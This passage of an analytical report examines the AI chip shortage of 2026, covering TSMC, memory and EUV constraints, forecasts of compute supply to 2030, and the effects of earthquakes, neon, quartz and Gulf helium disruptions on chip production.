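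Epoch AI acknowledges several limitations. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the token counts are, or how much of the growth comes from small, cheap ones. Prices changed during the period, which affects usage. The researchers also assumed the model stays the same, although better methods are quickly making smaller models as good as today's large ones. The Apple figure is a daily spending cap for some engineers, so it probably overstates typical use.

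More basically, the tenfold growth counts only tokens that companies actually served. If they served ten times as many tokens while the capacity of their chips grew 3.4 times, they made up the difference with smaller models, more efficient software or chips that had been underused. The growth in tokens is therefore also evidence of how much more companies can get out of their chips. A measure of the shortage would also need to count the requests they turned away, which this figure leaves out. The estimate supports the claim that demand is rising faster than hardware, but it isn't a reliable measure of the gap.

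### What phone and PC buyers lose

AI companies are not the ones losing most from the shortage. They can pay more for chips than the makers of phones and computers can, and the clearest effects so far are in memory. The market researcher IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity. Android Authority (December 2026) reported IDC's forecasts in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*:

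| | IDC's forecast |
|---|---|
| Average smartphone price in 2026 | Up about 29% |
| Shipments of phones and of PCs in 2026 | Down about 14% each |
| Shipments of phones and of PCs in 2027 | Down again |
| Phones priced under $200 | About 180 million in 2027, against 533 million in 2025 |

The shortage affects the cheapest phones most because memory makes up a larger share of their cost and their buyers are least able to pay more. If IDC is right, two-thirds of the phones under $200 will disappear from the market in two years. Some of these buyers will pay more for a phone, and others will keep the one they have.

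The pressure on phone makers is less clear in wafer supply. TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips rose by 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to 张, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose by 22% and reached 68% of the total. This doesn't prove that phone makers got all the wafers they wanted, because they usually buy more chips in the autumn and revenue reflects prices as well as quantities. The figures suggest that phone makers' purchases grew more slowly than AI companies' and that their wafer supply did not collapse.

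The difference may come from how the two industries respond to a shortage. Memory makers have raised prices steeply, which forces out buyers with thin margins. Wei promised at TSMC's shareholder meeting in June to keep prices stable, according to *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand* (Morales, 2026). When a seller doesn't raise prices enough to balance supply and demand, it has to decide who gets the goods. A phone maker that has bought from TSMC for years may keep some of the wafers it would have lost in an auction.

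AI companies can draw on memory and wafers that now go to other industries, but only to a limited extent. Wei expects PC makers to cope by putting less memory in each machine. If AI and other committed orders already take half of all memory, taking the rest would only double that share. The gain in usable memory would be smaller still, because a wafer of HBM yields far fewer usable gigabytes than a wafer of ordinary memory. After that, AI companies would have to wait for new factories.

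### The moving end date

TSMC has been predicting the end of the AI chip shortage since 2023, and the date keeps moving away.

| Date of statement | What TSMC lacked | Expected relief |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Advanced packaging | In about 18 months, or early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Advanced packaging | Supply tight through 2025, relief in 2026 |
| January 2026 | Wafers | Gap narrower in 2028–2029 |
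| June 2026 | Wafers, packaging and equipment | "A long time" |

TSMC's early forecasts were fairly accurate about the input they covered. In 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, forecast when the packaging shortage would ease. Pressure on CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, did ease in the spring of 2025, almost exactly when he expected. The AI chip shortage continued because high-bandwidth memory and then wafers became the scarce input, so a forecast for packaging alone did little to predict the supply of finished chips.

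Chip packaging may also be getting scarce again. Mint called it another bottleneck in December, although TSMC's finance chief had promised in October to provide enough CoWoS packaging capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Demand also kept growing faster than TSMC expected, as its repeated revisions of its equipment needs show. During 2026 Wei said that the shortage would last into 2027 and beyond, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*. At the June meeting he spoke of "a long time" but also predicted that suppliers would find a balance, because "They do not want to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year." In October the company did not directly answer when asked whether the wafer shortage would get worse in 2027, ServerNews reported. These statements are consistent if Wei expects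 the shortage to ease slowly, but they don't include a date for its end.

### Chips or electricity

AI chips need data centers with cooling and power, and some people think electricity already limits AI more than chips do. If so, a moderate fall in chip output would do less harm than the chipocalypse story suggests, at least at first, because there would already be more chips than data centers could run.

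Wei has taken the opposite view since January, when he told investors that one of the cloud companies had told TSMC it started planning its power supply five or six years earlier and that its bottleneck was silicon from TSMC. A customer that wants more chips has an obvious reason to say that power is no problem. Wei said that TSMC had also looked at the supply of turbines, server racks and cooling systems and had found no serious trouble.

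By October TSMC had stopped relying on its customers' word and sent its own teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centers. Wei reported that the results so far were good and that the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, because it would be left with empty factories if the data centers were not ready. But Wei gave no figures, and he was speaking to investors, who like to hear that demand is safe.

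Some evidence points the other way. According to ServerNews, a June report found that work had begun on only half of the American data centers due to open in 2026. The other half would almost certainly open late. ServerNews also noted resistance to connecting a large Oracle data center in Wisconsin to the grid.

Both accounts can be true. When chips are scarce, a delayed building doesn't have to leave any idle, because the owner can install them at another site that is ready. Power would be the binding constraint for the whole industry only if the finished sites together had room for fewer chips than the factories delivered. Chips would then pile up in warehouses and buyers would delay orders. In December, buyers were still asking TSMC for more. That doesn't rule out a pile-up, because customers order wafers many months before they need a place to put the finished chips, so TSMC would learn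 of one late.

On this evidence, chips were the tighter limit overall in 2026, though perhaps only slightly, and power was the limit at particular sites. If TSMC had been able to double its output of AI chips that summer, unfinished data centers would probably have become the main limit within months.

### What AI achieved during the shortage

AI kept improving despite the shortage. Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September, as Todd (October 2026) reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

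On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

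These results are strong evidence that a serious chip shortage need not halt AI progress. Developers trained these models after at least two years in which buyers could not get all the chips they wanted. The shortage also affected some buyers more than others. OpenAI found enough chips for the Navier–Stokes work in the same year that phone makers struggled to buy memory. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, about a century for a single agent.

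These results are much weaker evidence about a real collapse in supply. The number of AI chips in use was growing quickly throughout, so nobody has yet seen what frontier labs do when it stops growing. The results also don't show how much faster AI would have improved with more chips. Todd's forecast was too low, but a lab with twice the compute might still have reached 94% months earlier.

A wafer takes about five months to become a finished chip, and companies then need time to install it and train a model on it. The models of September 2026 therefore depend more on chips from 2025 than on chips from 2026. If the wafer shortage has slowed research at the frontier labs, the effect may not appear until the models of 2027.

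## Forecasts of chip supply up to 2030

TSMC has given no date for the end of the shortage, but several forecasters have estimated how much computing power the chip industry could supply by 2030. They disagree about whether the industry will be limited by electricity, cautious investors, cost, or the number of EUV machines that ASML can build. None of them expects chip output to fall in peacetime.

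### Epoch AI's 2024 estimate

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, August 2024) examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, measured by their total number of calculations. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. If the trend continued, the largest run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹, or 10,000 times as many. That is roughly the increase from GPT-2, a rudimentary model from 2019, to GPT-4.

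The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | What could run short | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power for a network of American data centers | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | Packaging capacity and HBM | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | Text, images and video to learn from | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | Time, because some steps of training must follow one another | 150,000 to 5 million |

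The chip forecast starts with advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the two inputs that were scarce at the time. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts for HBM growth ranged from 45% to 60% a year. Sales forecasts from TSMC and AMD implied 35% to 60% more GPUs each year. The forecast therefore allows for output growth of 30% to 100% a year. It assumes that the best-supplied lab would hold 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips, use about 80% of its share for training, and train for two to nine months. In the median case, one lab would have the equivalent of 100 million H100s for a single run, enough for 45,000 times GPT-4's compute, with a plausible range of 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents.

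Electricity looked like the tighter limit. A training run that kept to the trend would need about 6 gigawatts, and the researchers expected the largest single campuses to have between 1 and 5 gigawatts, so the lab would have to spread the run over several sites.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which relies on forecasts of this kind, estimates that 10,000 times GPT-4's compute is on trend for 2030 and that 100,000 times is possible. The higher figure equals the top of Sevilla's range for what electricity supply would allow, so reaching it would require nearly everything to go right.

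Supply has since grown faster than the trend required. Sevilla and colleagues calculated that an on-trend training run would need almost 20 million H100e. A lab with a fifth of the world's chips would have that many once the world total reached about 100 million. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year on record, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate, the total would pass 100 million in the second half of 2027, about three years ahead of schedule.

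The researchers were less accurate about the bottleneck. They expected GPUs for data centers to take about 20% of leading-edge wafers, and their main scenario left out the possibility that GPUs would dominate those production lines. By 2026, AI chips were taking more than half of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers, and chips seemed to be a tighter limit than power. A forecast of the total can evidently be about right even if it misidentifies the bottleneck, because companies spend the most on whatever is scarcest.

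Sevilla's team also considered only whether a training run of that size was technically feasible, not whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it would cost. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still described scaling to 2030 as feasible, but listed investor sentiment, along with chip supply, as something that could credibly slow it.

### Longer waits and cautious investors

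Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho built a forecast around that brake in September 2025. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, they argued that nobody will commit a trillion dollars to AI chips in one go, because the returns are too uncertain. Investors will pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to earn money, and then decide about the next one. The lead time, from planning a project to releasing the model it produces, gets longer as projects get bigger:

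| What the lab needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

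Edelman and Ho conclude that each tenfold increase in compute investment adds about a year to lead times. They estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The table alone suggests a delay of about two years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold steps and each step adds an extra year. Edelman and Ho get five years because their delay accumulates, since investors who wait for results before each decision lose the added time again at every later step. Edelman and Ho describe this in words and a graph but give no equation, which makes it hard to check.

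They also name several things that could prove them wrong. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, which normally takes one to two years. Better tests of a model's economic value might let investors decide whether to invest before a product is on sale. A lab could also keep increasing the size of its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other work, although it would have fewer for experiments.

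OpenAI's spending on compute has sped up so far. It reportedly spent $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Josh You. That is a threefold increase in a year, compared with the 2.2-fold increase that Edelman and Ho started from. Many buyers have also responded to long waits by ordering earlier. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that part of Google's 2026 budget consists of deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (CNA, 2026) reported that ASML's customers have shown interest in ordering machines for 2029 and even 2030.

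The caution that Edelman and Ho describe is real, though. According to Patel, suppliers refused to sign contracts with OpenAI for about four months, until it had raised the money to pay them. Anthropic deliberately signed for less compute than it might need because it feared bankruptcy, and then had to look for chips at short notice and high prices. Its experience is likely to make other labs less willing to wait. The forecast's longest delays come in the 2030s, so one good year for OpenAI is only weak evidence against it.

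### How long the labs can outgrow the industry

A frontier lab can get more chips when total output grows or by taking a larger share of it. Josh You tried to work out how long labs can keep increasing their share. He estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. OpenAI used about 1.7 million and Anthropic at least 1 million, together 15% to 20% of the total. The five best-supplied developers, which also include xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, probably had less than half. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and systems such as the one that picks posts for Instagram feeds.

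OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If the two leading labs start with 20% and keep up that lead, their share grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

This gives a share of 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 84% after five. The share reaches 80% when (4 ÷ 3)^t equals 4, which takes 4.8 years. Counting from the end of 2025, that is autumn 2030.

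The date is sensitive to both growth rates. If the world total grows only 2.6-fold a year, as it did most recently, and the labs still grow fourfold, they reach 80% in 3.2 years, early in 2029. If all five developers together start at 45% and grow fourfold a year while the world total triples, they reach 80% in only two years. You calls his own version naive, and it mainly shows that the labs can outgrow the world total for a few years at most. Some of the shift has already happened. Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, as part of a deal costing up to $15 billion a year.

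Once the labs hold nearly everything, they can't grow faster than the industry. To keep their compute growing fourfold, the whole industry would have to grow fourfold too, and somebody would have to pay for it. The necessary growth in spending is the growth in compute divided by the improvement in compute per dollar:

- In 2025 the big cloud companies raised their capital spending by 70% and the world's compute tripled. Each year's dollars therefore went about 1.8 times as far (3 ÷ 1.7). Fourfold growth would then require spending to rise 2.3-fold a year.
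- Over a longer period, chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. Fourfold growth would then require spending to triple.

Spending has to more than double every year on either assumption. You suggests a starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. If spending then grew 2.3-fold a year, it would reach about $12 trillion in 2030, around a tenth of current annual world output. Capital spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the leading cloud companies, so the additional money would have to come from lenders, new investors or AI revenue. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

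AI revenue is growing quickly enough that the question is serious. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But $30 billion is a small fraction of a trillion, and You doubts that the pace can last. He expects the labs' compute to grow more slowly after a few years, but sees no reason for progress to stop abruptly in 2029. Even if spending stays flat, labs add chips every year, the chips improve, and labs can train new models on the chips they already have.

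### The limit on EUV machines

Dylan Patel told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the industry lacks clean rooms for new equipment in 2026 and 2027. He expects the number of EUV machines, which print the chips, to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He considers this limit harder to remove than the current ones, because chipmakers can't quickly get more of the machines even if they spend more money.

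His calculation begins with one gigawatt of data centers full of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Making those chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometer logic and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers average roughly five passes each, which brings the total to about 2 million.

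Patel puts the working speed of an EUV machine at about 75 wafers an hour and its running time at 90%:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines, and he expected ASML to deliver 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade. If all of them were used to make AI chips, they could produce enough for 200 gigawatts of data centers a year.

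The arithmetic is correct, but a machine delivered late in 2030 can't contribute much that year, because ASML has to take it apart, fly it to the customer and spend many months rebuilding it there. Counting only machines delivered by the end of 2029 leaves about 600, enough for at most about 180 gigawatts.

ASML has already raised its plans beyond Patel's figures. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 for the year, announced 30% more for 2027, and said it was investigating another 30% for 2028. That would bring it to about 110 machines in 2028, reaching Patel's figure for the end of the decade roughly two years early. If it delivered 110 again in 2029, the ceiling for 2030 would be about 190 gigawatts. The difference is small because most of the machines that will be running in 2030 are already in use or on order. Even doubling output in 2029 would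 add only about 30 gigawatts.

The speed of the machines could matter more than their number. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a rated speed of at least 220 wafers an hour for the current model and 260 for the next. Patel's figure of 75 is about a third of the current model's rated speed, and he left out future improvements to keep the arithmetic simple. If upgrades and newer models raised the average working speed from 75 to 100 wafers an hour, the ceiling would rise from 190 to about 250 gigawatts. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has named upgrades and faster models as ways to relieve the shortage, CNA reported.

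ASML can't easily build many more EUV machines, because it depends on thousands of specialized suppliers. One of them, the German company Carl Zeiss, makes the mirrors that guide the extreme ultraviolet light inside each machine. Patel thinks that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and that newcomers would take years to learn it. He also blames a lack of conviction along the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a certain number of chips, Nvidia orders parts for somewhat fewer, and each supplier further down prepares for fewer still.

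ASML has since conceded that it can't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. The first phase of its large new site in Eindhoven won't open until 2029. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 17, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That is a pace of 68 a year, in line with its planned capacity of around 65 for 2026.

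Chipmakers could get around the limit by making AI chips in older factories that don't need EUV. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that this might happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but that the chips would perform much worse than their raw speed suggests. A large model runs on many chips at once, and less capable chips have to send more data to each other, which is slow. Without EUV, a factory making 7-nanometer chips also needs up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine with EUV. Memory makers could get far more memory from each EUV pass by stacking memory cells vertically, but they don't expect to produce this kind of memory before the end of the decade.

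The ceiling of 190 gigawatts a year is well above current output but well below what the labs say they want. Patel expects about 20 gigawatts of new AI capacity in the United States in 2026. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take a little over a quarter of the ceiling. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI, and Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year. Together, these come to over 250 gigawatts a year, not counting chips for phones.

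In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the world would have 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from that estimate but assumes slower growth, mainly because of constraints on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

### A forecast that multiplies in war

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put odds on chip supply and on war, where the other forecasters estimated quantities. Their paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) was an entry in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions for reaching it by 2043 and gave each one odds, on the assumption that the conditions before it had come true:

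| Condition | Odds |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| The equivalent of a human worker costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
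| Wars, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. It would still be only 1.2% if chip supply were certain and war impossible, because the other conditions, above all the 16% for running costs, account for most of the reduction.

Multiplying ten probabilities below 100% almost always gives a low result. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have about an 11% chance of all succeeding. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this but replied that each of their probabilities already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. For instance, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories far faster than today's world does.

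One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post for *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* asked what exactly its 60% probability for algorithms covers. The paper's reasons for this figure included the many things that go wrong in complicated projects, and the later conditions seemed to count some of the same failures again. If so, the product of the probabilities is too low.

A second dispute was about whether AI could help to build its own supply of chips. In the forum discussion, one side replied that an AGI can't speed up the factories needed to train it, since it doesn't exist until they are finished. Only weaker AI can help, they argued, and experience with weaker AI gave no sign of an explosion in construction. The reply is sound but leaves out money. AI can also speed up chip factories if customers spend enough on it to finance them. This has been happening since 2025,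 and it explains much of TSMC's larger budget.

The condition about chips looks more likely now than it did in 2023, since the world's compute has been growing 2.5- to 3-fold a year. The low odds on running costs also look doubtful. Patel reports that labs have been renting H100s for up to $2.40 an hour, about a tenth of the $25 limit. By some estimates, a human brain does about as many calculations per second as one H100. If that is roughly right, hardware is already cheap enough, and the remaining problem is finding algorithms that use it as well as a brain does. But other estimates of the brain's computing power are far higher.

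The 70% estimate for avoiding a derailing war has been tested less. A 30% chance of such a war by 2043, spread evenly over the period, is a little under 2% a year, or about 12% by the end of 2030. At that rate, three and a half years without one would be expected. The estimate also leaves no room for recovery after a war, although an industry that lost its factories in 2028 would have 15 years to rebuild them before 2043.

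Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that massive progress, and even superhuman AGI that is too expensive for wide use, would fall short of their definition. They did not predict that AI progress would stop, so citing the 0.4% as evidence of a coming stall misuses it.

### Which limit comes first

The forecasts about chips are more compatible than they look, because the limits they describe arrive at about the same time. By Patel's estimate, a gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $50 billion. At that price the total spending of about $1 trillion in 2026 buys 20 gigawatts. If spending keeps growing by 70% a year, as it has recently, and the price per gigawatt stays the same, the figures develop as follows:

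| Year | AI capital spending | New capacity it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 20 gigawatts |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 34 gigawatts |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 58 gigawatts |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 98 gigawatts |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 167 gigawatts |

Spending in 2030 would then exceed $8 trillion and nearly use up the EUV ceiling of about 190 gigawatts, even if nobody made phone or PC chips on those machines. Investors could easily refuse to spend $3 trillion in 2028 or $5 trillion in 2029, well before ASML's machines ran out of capacity. Money therefore looks like the likelier limit before 2030. If AI earns enough to keep investors paying, EUV looks likelier. EUV capacity could still run out first if ASML falls short of the expansion it plans for 2027 and 2028, or if chipmakers reserve a large share of the machines for other products.

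Evidence can settle the two remaining disagreements. Edelman and Ho expect long waits to make investors hold back, but most buyers since then have ordered earlier. Patel expects the suppliers at the bottom of the chain to be too cautious, but ASML's two increases in planned capacity suggest that they are slowly becoming less so. Both sides agree that compute will keep growing through 2030, and that it can't keep growing as fast as it did in 2025 unless the economy changes a great deal. Slower growth in compute would probably slow the improvement of AI models too, but none of these forecasts includes a detailed estimate of how much.

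The cloud companies will publish their 2027 spending plans early in the year, and a rise well below 70% would support Edelman and Ho. ASML plans to update its long-term outlook on June 10, 2027, when it should become clear whether 110 machines a year is a peak or the number will keep rising.

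## Earthquakes, accidents and missing materials

The forecasts to 2030 leave out accidents. Since 2020, storms, fires, earthquakes and two wars have interrupted parts of the chip supply chain, but none has measurably reduced the output of AI chips.

| Shock | Supply lost | Stocks | Length | Effect on chip output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shortage, 2020–23 | Mostly older chips, as demand outran output | Typical buyer down from 40 days to under 5 | About three years | World chip sales up 26% in 2021, but millions of cars unbuilt |
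| Ukrainian neon, 2022 | About half of the neon pure enough for chips | Two months or more at the largest chipmakers | Years, for one of two main plants | No reported cut |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Much of TSMC's machinery | None possible for machine time | Up to three days | Loss of about $92 million |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Part of TSMC's machinery | None possible for machine time | Days | Loss of about $160 million |
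| Spruce Pine quartz, 2024 | 70% to 90% of the purest quartz | Probably months, spread along the chain | Two to four weeks | No reported cut |
| Gulf helium, 2026 | About a third of world supply | Two to six months | Nine months so far | No cut reported by a chipmaker |

### The shortage of 2020–23

The global chip shortage began with a forecasting mistake. Ceze (2021) explained in *The Perfect Storm* that chip factories cut capacity because they expected a recession, but people then spent more of their lives on screens and bought more electronics than before. He feared that the shortage could cause a major decline in AI breakthroughs. His company sold software that gets more out of existing chips, so he had some commercial interest in people taking the shortage seriously.

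AI chips remained available, and Nvidia's data-center revenue, much of it from AI chips, rose 58% to $10.6 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022. Carmakers fared much worse. Many had canceled orders early in the pandemic and lost their place to other customers. A US Commerce Department survey found that the median buyer's stock of chips fell from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021, so a stoppage at a supplier could affect an assembly line within a week. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the auto industry lost production of 7.7 million vehicles in 2021.

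The blackouts, fires and storms that *Chips at Risk* lists among the causes did different kinds of harm. In February 2021 a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas. The machines survived, but Samsung lost about 71,000 wafers and needed more than a month to return to normal. A month later a fire at Renesas's car-chip factory in Naka, Japan, burned about 5% of one clean-room floor and ruined some 20 machines. Renesas took about three months to regain full capacity.

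### Two earthquakes in Taiwan

The earthquake of April 3, 2024 was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. TSMC had over 70% of its machines running again within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It reported no damage to its critical machines, including its EUV machines. It scrapped some unfinished wafers and put the loss at NT$3 billion after insurance, about 0.4% of that quarter's revenue.

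The January 2025 earthquake was weaker but struck closer to Tainan, where TSMC makes many of its most advanced chips. It cost the company more, at NT$5.3 billion, or about 0.6% of quarterly revenue. Press estimates of scrapped wafers went as high as about 30,000, which would be under 1% of the 3.3 million TSMC shipped that quarter. The company's revenue was still within the range it had forecast a few days before the earthquake.

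Both earthquakes stopped machines but broke few of them. A wafer takes months to make, so a scrapped one delays a customer's order by weeks, but a factory that can restart in three days loses at most about 1% of a year's production. An earthquake that threw EUV machines out of alignment or cracked a building would be much worse, and TSMC has not had one since it began using EUV.

### Neon and quartz

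Older lithography machines, which still print most of the layers in an advanced chip, use lasers filled mainly with neon. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, supplied about half of the world's neon pure enough for these lasers when Russia invaded in February 2022, and both stopped production. Ingas was in Mariupol, which Russian forces largely destroyed.

Chipmakers had a warning in 2014, when neon prices rose about sixfold or more around Russia's annexation of Crimea. Laser makers then found ways to use less of the gas and to recycle it, and some buyers lined up other suppliers. The consultancy Techcet estimated in 2022 that the largest chipmakers had stocks for two months or more. Those stocks gave them time to buy elsewhere, mainly in China, and to start new production. By October 2022 SK Hynix was getting 40% of its neon from a South Korean producer.

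A quartz shortage would take much longer to affect chip production. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, and 70% to 90% of that quartz, depending on the estimate, comes from mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in late September 2024. The two mining companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, found only limited damage to their plants and restarted within about two to four weeks. Chip factories would have run short only after stocks of quartz, crucibles, silicon ingots and wafers had run down. The mines reopened long before that could happen, so the flood is weak evidence of how losing Spruce Pine for a year would affect chip production.

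### Helium from the Gulf

The war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026 caused a much longer interruption. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic meters in 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Nearly all of Qatar's helium came from one industrial complex, Ras Laffan. QatarEnergy, the state company that runs it, stopped production there on March 2 after Iranian drone attacks, according to Jacobs's *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*. The Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out, closed to most shipping at about the same time.

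Further strikes in March damaged two of Qatar's 14 gas-liquefaction units. QatarEnergy announced that its helium exports would fall by 14% a year as a result, a loss of less than 5% of world supply. If that figure is right, most of the lost helium came from undamaged plants that had stopped and cargoes that could not leave. But CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that the operators of Ras Laffan did not answer questions about damage to the helium equipment itself, so the 14% may be too low or too high.

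Shipments recovered only partly. Washington and Tehran agreed to a ceasefire in June, but American strikes resumed on July 8, according to TASS's *Qatar’s LNG exports hit highest level since start of US-Iran conflict* (2026). In November, tankers were on course to carry 3.3 million tonnes of Qatari gas, many with their tracking signals off, compared with more than 6.5 million tonnes a month before the war, according to The National's *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (2026). Helium travels separately in insulated containers, so gas shipments are at best a rough guide to helium shipments. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30% of the world's helium supply was still missing that month.

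### Why chip factories kept running

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals. At Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota, 40% to 50% of the machines need it, and the company's president told CBS News that the whole factory would shut down without it (*Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*). Neon could replace helium for some uses, but the physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much.

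In March Tom's Hardware expected factories to feel the shortage within weeks. How long a factory can last on its stock depends on how much of its supply has gone:

months of cover = stock in months of normal use ÷ share of purchases missing

South Korea had about four months' worth of helium in early April and had bought 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Asia Chipmakers Move to Tackle Helium Strain as Intel Gains Relative Buffer* (2026). With only Qatari supplies cut off, that stock would have lasted about six months, until early October. TSMC had a little over two months' worth. Published figures for Taiwan's reliance on Qatar differ widely. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, gives nearly 88% of rare-gas imports in 2025, while Firstpost gives about 30% of helium purchases. TSMC's stock would have run out around the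 middle of June on Hsiao's figure and in late October on Firstpost's. Its factories were still running in December, with customers asking for more wafers, so it must have received new supplies.

Most of those supplies came from the United States, the largest producer. CBS News reported, based on Census Bureau data, that American helium exports had risen 70% since the war began. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each buying more helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Switching was complicated because suppliers had to move special containers and chipmakers had to approve the new gas. The helium consultant Phil Kornbluth had warned in March that this could take months if Ras Laffan stayed shut for more than two weeks. Samsung and SK Hynix accepted higher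 prices in return for long-term contracts with Linde and Air Products, which get their helium mainly from American sources.

Chipmakers, which consume a fifth to a quarter of the world's helium, could also take it from other users. If losing Qatar's helium cut the prewar supply by a third and chipmakers used as much as before, everyone else would have over 40% less. A University of Chicago laboratory that cools its research magnets with helium faced a similar cut when its supplier offered it half of what it had used the year before.

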